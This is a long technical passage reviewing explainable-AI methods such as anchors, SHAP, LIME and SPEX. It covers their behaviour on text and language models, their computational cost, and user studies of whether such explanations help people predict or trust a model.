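For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced withheld words with similar words of the same part of speech, so the altered sentences stayed coherent and kept their length. This method produced the anchor "not" and "bad" for "This movie is not bad". Their released software by default replaces words with the token "UNK", for "unknown". Seldon's *anchor text*, a documentation page for the Alibi library, gives the same default. With their default settings, both programs therefore use a different method from the one in the paper.

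For images, the units were patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The method kept the patches in the rule and laid another image over the rest. When it explained why the Inception-V3 network labelled a photograph "beagle", the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. In the altered images, which Ribeiro and colleagues call "admittedly bizarre", the network gave "beagle" a probability above 90% even when the dog had no legs, had a human body, or appeared underwater or in the sky. This shows that the network can apply the label without features a person would consider essential. But precision measured on such images is weak evidence of precision on ordinary photographs, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn against using these perturbations to compare explanations across images.

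"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" also explains a system that answers questions about pictures. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" about a photograph of a dog, the system answered "dog", and the anchor was the word "What". It gave the same answer to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", so its answer clearly depended little on the rest of the question. Yet it answered "white" to "What color is the wall?", which also contains "What". This doesn't contradict the anchor's 95% precision, because the altered questions all had the length and grammar of the original and none resembled the one about the wall. The rule therefore covers a much narrower range of questions than it appears to.

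*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to vision-language models. It treats question tokens and image tokens as players in one game, so a user can compare how much each group contributes to an answer.

### What text anchors provably return

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) proved that sampling in the default text method is equivalent to replacing each word outside the rule independently with probability 1/2. Each added word therefore halves a rule's coverage, so the rule with the greatest coverage is the shortest one, as Lopardo and Garreau (2022) note in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*.

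An anchor's coverage among real texts can differ from its coverage under the coin-flip calculation. For one restaurant review, the anchor was the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97. Its coverage is 1/16, or about 6%, by the coin-flip calculation, but 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain all four words. An anchor of four rare words would have the same coin-flip coverage but might apply to no other review.

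The proofs assume an idealised search that examines every rule, keeps those that are precise enough, and picks the shortest, breaking ties by precision. They also assume that the classifier's only input is how often each word occurs, weighted by how rare the word is across the dataset. "UNK" isn't in the classifier's vocabulary, so replacing a word with it is the same as deleting the word. Under these assumptions, a word that has no effect on the classifier's output never appears in the anchor. The released program doesn't guarantee this, because it only estimates precision.

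An anchor can omit a word that the classifier requires if the review repeats that word often enough. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor for "Food is very good!" consists of those two words. If the review says "very" four times, a rule with only "good" fails when all four disappear, which has a probability of 1/16. The rule's precision is therefore 0.9375, which is too low, so the anchor still includes "very". With a fifth "very", the precision of "good" alone rises to 0.969, and the anchor omits "very". Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch in most of 100 runs of the released program.

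SHAP scores also change with repetition if each occurrence of a word is a separate unit. When absent words are deleted and the text contains one "very", "very" and "good" score 0.5 each. With five occurrences of "very", "good" scores 5/6 and each "very" scores 1/30. If all occurrences of a word form one unit, as they do in LIME, the scores stay at 0.5 each and the anchor keeps both words.

For a linear classifier, the idealised anchor search adds only words that push towards the prediction, in order of coefficient times rarity weight, until the rule is precise enough. The proof relies on an approximation that works best for long texts. When SHAP removes words by deleting them, the score of a single occurrence is exactly this product, so the two methods agree on the order. They can disagree if SHAP treats all occurrences of a word as one unit, because a common word with a modest coefficient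 may get the highest score.

Lopardo and colleagues checked this prediction on logistic regressions trained on three sets of reviews. They measured the overlap between each anchor and the words that the theory predicts, as a share of all the words in either set:

| Reviews | All positive predictions | Predicted probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
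| IMDB | 0.32 | 0.59 |

They consider the theory confirmed, but an overlap of a third is weak support. The program chooses randomly among qualifying rules, which lowers the overlap for confident predictions, so the theory is a useful guide only to less confident ones. Results were similar for neural networks with up to 20 layers, where the model's partial derivatives replaced the coefficients. The overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive predictions.

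Even a correct text anchor can leave out part of a simple model's rule. Lopardo and Garreau tested a classifier that accepts any review that contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the anchor is only "good". SHAP scores computed by deleting words are 2/3 for "good" and 1/6 each for "not" and "bad", so they at least show that the other two words can matter.

### Turning an answer into a number

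Neither method can directly explain a paragraph-long answer from a language model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one property of the output at a time. For example, a system translating "This is the question we must address" into Portuguese used "Esta", the feminine form of "this". The anchor for that word was "This", "is" and "question", which makes sense because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine.

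SHAP needs a number, and researchers have used several:

- The score of one chosen token, such as "true" in a true-or-false question.
- The probability of the original answer. The model receives the altered prompt, and the value is how likely it would be to produce the same text as before, usually as an average log-probability per token.
- The similarity of the new answer to the original. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the value is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
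- A combination of correctness and confidence, for questions with a known answer.

These numbers can lead to different explanations. Suppose removing one symptom from a prompt changes the answer from "The patient most likely has malaria" to "The patient most likely has dengue". The two sentences are very similar as text, so the third measure may barely change, while the probability of the original answer may fall sharply.

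In *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the printed formula gives a correct answer its average log-probability and a wrong answer zero. Because a log-probability is never positive, this scores wrong answers at least as high as right ones. The sign is worth checking before reusing the method.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that SHAP scores may therefore not add up. The calculation uses v(S) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two no longer cancel if each comes from a fresh answer. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it restores the sum but hides the randomness from the user. Storing the average of several answers for each set would be better but would take more computation.

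Naudot and colleagues also list the dummy axiom as satisfied without stored answers, but their proof covers only a feature whose measured contributions are all exactly zero. With random answers, an irrelevant symptom will usually get a small non-zero score by chance.

### Model calls for a prompt of 400 tokens

With a fixed stand-in, each value v(S) takes one model call. A prompt of 400 tokens has 2⁴⁰⁰ sets, so exact scores are out of the question, and even the cheaper methods need many calls:

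| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Every set of tokens | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 100 random orders of the tokens | 40,000 |
| Trees fitted to random masks | 7,000 to 28,000 |
| Sliding window of three tokens | 3,200 |
| Every set of ten sentences | 1,024 |
| Removing one token at a time | 401 |

At one second per call, 100 random orders would take 11 hours. Models that reason at length before answering would take even longer, because every call includes the reasoning.

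Grouping tokens into larger units saves the most computation. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) divides a short prompt into four fields, which have only 16 subsets, so it can compute exact Banzhaf values. The "anchor" in its title is a number planted in the prompt to bias the answer, not a rule. Other methods score whole paragraphs first, then the sentences or words within them.

However, a group's score is not always the sum of its members' scores. In the classifier that accepts text containing either "good" or both "not" and "bad", the words "not" and "bad" score 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3. Treated as a single unit, "not bad" scores 1/2.

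Xin and colleagues studied the worked examples that people put in a prompt to show a model how to reason. They grouped tokens into mathematical expressions, because a token such as a single digit means little by itself. Their sampling method needs at most 2mn² calls for n expressions and m samples per set size. With n = 20 and m = 10, this is 8,000 calls, compared with about a million possible sets of expressions. They counted the expressions with a positive average score in each set of examples and compared the count with the model's accuracy on five mathematics datasets. The average correlation was 0.51 for Llama 2 (13B), 0.33 for Llama 3 (8B) and 0.31 for Qwen2.5 (7B). They call the relationship robust, but individual correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82.

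Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding window method that calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time and keeps everything else in the prompt. In their tests on gpt-4.1-mini, with prompts listing 4 to 10 symptoms, its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms, while the time to calculate exact scores grew exponentially. The method can miss the importance of information that occurs twice. If a long prompt gives a deadline in both its first and last sentences, no window removes both, so the answer never changes and the deadline appears not to matter. Removing one token at a time has the same flaw.

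*TokenShapley* (2025), which attributes answers to tokens in the context, points to another shortcut. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar stored examples. Scores computed on such a model describe the language model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

### Searching for a few strong interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that only a few combinations of units strongly affect the output. It chooses which units to mask using ideas from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It can then identify the important combinations from the pattern of outputs without searching through all of them. The method handles about 1,000 units, but finding combinations of up to five among 100 units takes about 20,000 model calls.

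Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model calls by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so the method masks random halves of the input, fits trees to the model's outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. A formula then gives SHAP scores from the same fit. They used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n calls, which gives the range in the table for 400 tokens.

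Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, with 60 to 512 units per input. It predicted the outputs for new masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit without interactions. The largest models tested had eight billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the savings carry over to much larger ones.

They also report that SHAP scores did worse on this test than always guessing the average output. This is a reason not to add up SHAP scores to predict a model's output when half of a text is missing. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because local accuracy only requires the sum to be right for the complete text.

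Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem changed so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. The model should have agreed that "you should not pull the lever", but it disagreed 92.1% of the time. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful words, while SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation better than the separate scores do, but rewriting the story without those words would test it more directly.

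### Rules for language models

Anchor searches on language models have mostly explained short classifications. Yu and colleagues explained Llama 3's classifications of single film comments. Even for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary search took about four and a half minutes per text. Their method reuses earlier rules and can adapt them to new wording. For example, it can change the anchor "best" from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" to "nice" for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", because the two words have similar meanings.

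For longer inputs, *RUBEN* (2026) uses whole documents as units. It explains systems that retrieve documents and put them in the prompt before the language model answers. The user picks a property of the answer, such as being malicious, and the method looks for a minimal set of documents that always produces it. For example, a rule might be that the answer is malicious whenever documents 2 and 5 are both in the prompt. With five documents there are only 32 possible prompts, so a program could check every one, but the number doubles with each added document. If the model's answers vary randomly, one answer per prompt also can't show that a rule always holds.

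The rules in *RUBEN* have no exceptions, so they resemble exact sufficient reasons more than anchors, but they cover only prompts built from the retrieved documents. The documents in a rule are sufficient for the result but not necessary, since another set might also produce a malicious answer. The paper nevertheless describes them as necessary.

### Inputs that matter and how the model uses them

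Two models with the same outputs get the same explanation, however differently they work inside. One sentiment model might have memorised "not bad" as a phrase, while another might reverse the meaning of whatever follows "not". If they give the same scores to every altered copy, neither SHAP nor an anchor can distinguish them. Butler and colleagues distinguish between finding "what combinations of inputs matter", which their method does, and finding how the model computes its answer from them, which requires studying the model's internal parts.

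The same mathematics also works when the units are internal parts of the model. Butler and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They switched off various combinations of heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in the deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than a linear method did. Such scores show which heads the model depends on, but not what those heads do.

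When a model writes out its reasoning, removing a sentence from the prompt can change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. A SHAP score for the sentence doesn't separate these two effects. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the reasoning steps as units to be scored, which would show how much each step contributes to the answer.

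## Whether the explanations help people predict a model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input, and should know when they can't. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two tests of this ability. In forward simulation, people study some of the model's predictions with explanations, then predict its outputs for other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of it.

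If the approved loan applicant had a poor credit history instead of a clean one, a person who knows the original SHAP scores might subtract history's 16.25 points from 74 and expect a score of 57.75, which is enough for a loan. The actual score would be 34, so the lender would refuse. A person who knows the anchor, "high income and clean history", can see that it doesn't apply and would sensibly answer "I don't know", which avoids the mistake but doesn't predict the lender's decision.

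### Anchors against LIME

In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student worked with the income data and the re-arrest data, using anchors for one and LIME for the other. They first looked through ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's output for ten test cases. They then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. The students also predicted a question-answering system's answers to 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations.

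Students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In this study, precision is the share of a student's predictions that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of cases on which the student made a prediction.

| Task | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors | Seconds per prediction, LIME | Seconds per prediction, anchors |
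|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two explanations | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, one explanation | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two explanations | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

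Without explanations, the students' precision was 54.8% on the income data, 83.1% on the re-arrest data, and 61.5% and 68.4% on the two pictures. After seeing one anchor on the income data, they made no mistakes but answered fewer than half of the cases. With LIME, they answered nearly all of them and got about a third wrong. On the first picture, their precision was lower with LIME than without an explanation.

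Anchors did not always lead to higher precision than LIME. The two methods tied on the re-arrest data after one explanation, and LIME was slightly ahead on the income data after two. The samples are also small. The coverage figures are consistent with 13 students with ten cases each, so the 100% figure is based on about 56 predictions.

Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all cases that students predicted correctly, which is higher for LIME in every row. After one explanation of the income model, it is about 61% for LIME and 43% for anchors. But students using LIME also predicted about 28% of cases wrongly. Anchors therefore suit someone who can check unclear cases another way, such as by running the model, while LIME may suit someone who has to guess every time.

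Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors to LIME, and 24 expected to be more precise with anchors. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors.

The study did not include SHAP. Like LIME, SHAP gives a list of signed numbers with no indication of which other inputs they apply to, so people might apply its scores too broadly in the same way. But the two methods' numbers mean different things, so LIME's results don't show how well SHAP would do.

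Ribeiro and colleagues also used simulated users, programs that apply each explanation to new cases, to compare anchors and LIME. The simulated anchor user made a prediction only when the rule applied, so its precision was the rule's held-out precision (93.4% to 99.7%). A naive LIME user, which applied each explanation to every case, was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

In a fairer comparison, LIME predicted only when its linear model gave a high enough probability, with the threshold tuned to match the anchors' precision. LIME then covered more of the income cases than anchors did (17–22% against 8–11%) but fewer of the lending cases (5–12% against 17–29%). Real users couldn't do this tuning, because it used the test data and the right threshold ranged from 67% to 91%.

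A single anchor for the boosted-tree model of re-arrest applied to 4.8% of test cases on average. Ribeiro and colleagues found that ten anchors, chosen to cover as many different cases as possible, could together cover about 50%.

### What the original SHAP tests measured

In user tests for their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee described simple models to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. They reasoned that a good explanation should match the one given by a person who understands the model. The tests did not ask anyone to predict a model's output.

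In one test, 52 people read about three men who earned money based on the best quiz score among them. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men share the first $4 equally and only the best scorer adds the fifth dollar. In the other test, 30 people divided up a sickness score that was 2 for a patient with both fever and cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 otherwise. People's most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

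This is evidence that the Shapley division seems fair to people, at least in small games. It is only weak evidence that SHAP scores help people predict a model, as the sickness score shows. When a patient with both symptoms is compared with one who has neither, fever and cough each get a SHAP score of 1. If the cough went away, the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5, but someone who saw only the SHAP scores would probably expect it to fall to 1.

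### A stricter test

Hase and Bansal changed two features of the 2018 design. They required an answer for every case, because letting people skip cases favours explanations that apply to very few. They also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions. The 2018 students could often predict the model's answer by guessing who really earned more than $50,000, because a reasonably accurate model is usually right.

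In 39 tests with trained undergraduates, Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions about neural networks trained on income data and film reviews. The students predicted the same cases before and after seeing explanations. The table combines forward and counterfactual tests and gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
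| Change with LIME | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) |
| Change with anchors | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) |

LIME's gain on the income data is the only one here that is clearly above zero. The intervals for LIME and anchors overlap a lot, so the study doesn't establish that LIME is better. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two datasets. If none of the methods worked, at least one of those ten comparisons would still give a result as strong as LIME's (p = 0.014) about 13% of the time. Combining LIME, anchors and two other methods in one explanation didn't clearly help.

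The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If the 2018 students had tossed a coin whenever they chose "I don't know" on the income and re-arrest data, anchors would have led LIME by about 72% to 66% on income after one explanation and 71% to 64% on re-arrest after two. LIME would have led in the other two comparisons, by about 77% to 62% and 81% to 73%. Anchors consistently helped people recognise which cases they couldn't predict, an advantage that a test requiring an answer every time can't detect.

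For example, the model labelled the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". In an altered version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were different, so the anchor no longer applied. LIME gave all its chosen words tiny weights, which suggested that the label would stay positive, but it became negative. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 students predicted this change.

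Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model more accurately when they gave higher ratings. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. A small relationship is still possible, but ratings are a poor substitute for testing how well people can predict the model.

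### How data scientists read SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in the income data and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on it. Five used the SHAP library, and the other six used additive models, which people can read directly.

For one planted problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. Three noticed a problem with two columns that both recorded education and so split its importance. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate check on age, saw the same odd pattern, and concluded that all was good.

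A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists tested whether people notice a wrong explanation. Some saw the real plots, while others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The false plots lowered people's confidence in the model but made no significant difference to how reasonable they found the explanations, how many voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

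Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These percentages combine users of both tools, so the rates for SHAP users alone could differ. The SHAP users answered questions about their plots less accurately than the other group and found the work more demanding. However, the two groups had different plots as well as different methods, so the Shapley values may not be the cause.

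Participants with more machine learning experience tended to read the plots more accurately and to be more cautious about using the model, but one with four years' experience saw the rearranged plots and reported no red flags.

### Choosing between explanations that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, rather than the exact numbers.

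How much the methods disagree depends heavily on the data. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the model responds to tiny changes in the input. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP nearly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The comparison did not include anchors, and these measures would not suit them because anchors are rules that don't rank features.

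Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When participants saw a disagreement between the two explanations, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and one of the gradient methods only 7.0% of the time. Their main reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%).

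None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly. Choosing an explanation by intuition is especially risky when looking for faults in the model, because an explanation that reveals odd behavior will itself look odd.

Krishna and colleagues also asked people how they settle such disagreements at work, and report that 86% rely on arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know what to do. The sample was only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and two used measures of accuracy.

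One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and took the second as a reason not to trust the prediction. Both explanations could have been correct, since two methods can compare the applicant with different reference groups or explain different outputs. Checking those settings is a better first step than choosing the explanation one prefers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may reduce users' confusion, but two methods can agree and still both be of little help in predicting what the model will do next.

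### Decisions, confidence and reliance

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether explanations improve people's decisions, not whether they help people predict the model. The two goals differ because a fraud analyst, for example, needs to know whether a payment is fraudulent, and an analyst whose answers perfectly matched the model's would repeat its mistakes.

No SHAP variant reliably improved accuracy in the case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. The odds of a correct decision with an explanation were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without one. The standard errors were around 0.2, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. One counterfactual variant and scores with an average baseline each raised the odds of higher confidence by about half, nearly as much as conditional scores did. Ordinary marginal scores raised them by only 11%, which could be due to chance.

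Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that people accepted more of the model's errors. Participants did much worse on cases where the model's score was far from the truth. They may have followed the model, or those cases may have been hard for everyone.

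A direct test of over-reliance has to measure how often people follow a model's wrong predictions. It works best when the model is no more accurate than they are, so that copying it brings no advantage. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) matched the model's accuracy to that of people working without help, who had correctly predicted whether university students would drop out or graduate in slightly under 70% of cases. The researchers did this by limiting the model's training before they added SHAP explanations.

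The wording of an explanation can also affect reliance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made 6,400 decisions about incomes and students. They followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral written explanation than when it appeared alone (p = 0.03). The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation, and the effect seemed to disappear when the text was highly persuasive. This increase is over-reliance only if some of the additional predictions people followed were wrong.

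### Clinicians' ratings

Studies with clinicians tend to collect opinions, which are mostly favourable to SHAP. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave SHAP's summary plots 4.5 out of 5 and LIME's explanations 3.1. The comparison is uneven because the summary plots describe the whole model, while LIME explains the prediction for one patient. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals preferred SHAP combined with if-then rules in 30 of 42 responses. Their preference was weakest for the high-risk case, where 8 of the 14 chose the combination.

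Five clinicians gave SHAP average ratings between 3.6 and 4.6 out of 5 in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), which cautions that this is not evidence of clinical benefit. The same caution applies to all three studies because they used small groups, and because Hase and Bansal's results give no reason to assume that people who like an explanation can predict the model better.

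Since recruiting people is slow, some researchers use language models in their place. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts a model to act as a study participant, shows it five labelled examples from the income data, and asks it to judge a new case given the AI's prediction and an explanation. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can predict another model's output without using the explanation, so such a test needs a control without explanations, like the one Hase and Bansal used. Even with that control, a result for a language model may not hold for a loan officer.

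### The explanation or its display

Some of the problems come from how software presents SHAP scores. One of Kaur's participants wondered whether reading the size of each contribution from a plot required "some sort of calipers". In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), several heart specialists and other professionals found the axis labels and units unclear, but a short explanation cleared this up. They also asked for normal ranges next to patients' measurements. Better labels and a table of numbers could fix many of these problems.

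Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same screen design for all eight variants, so the differences in confidence and clarity came from the scores rather than the display. The odds of participants calling an explanation clear were about 1.5 times the average when SHAP drew each withheld feature from a different person, and about 0.6 times the average with an all-zero baseline.

The advantage of anchors in the 2018 study probably has two causes. A rule specifies which cases it covers, and LIME's weights don't contain that information, no matter how they're displayed. Students also had to add up LIME's weights in their heads, which many found harder than applying a rule, though an on-screen calculator could have done the addition for them. Separating the two causes would take an experiment that gives some LIME or SHAP users the calculator and others a warning when a new case is too different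 from the one explained.
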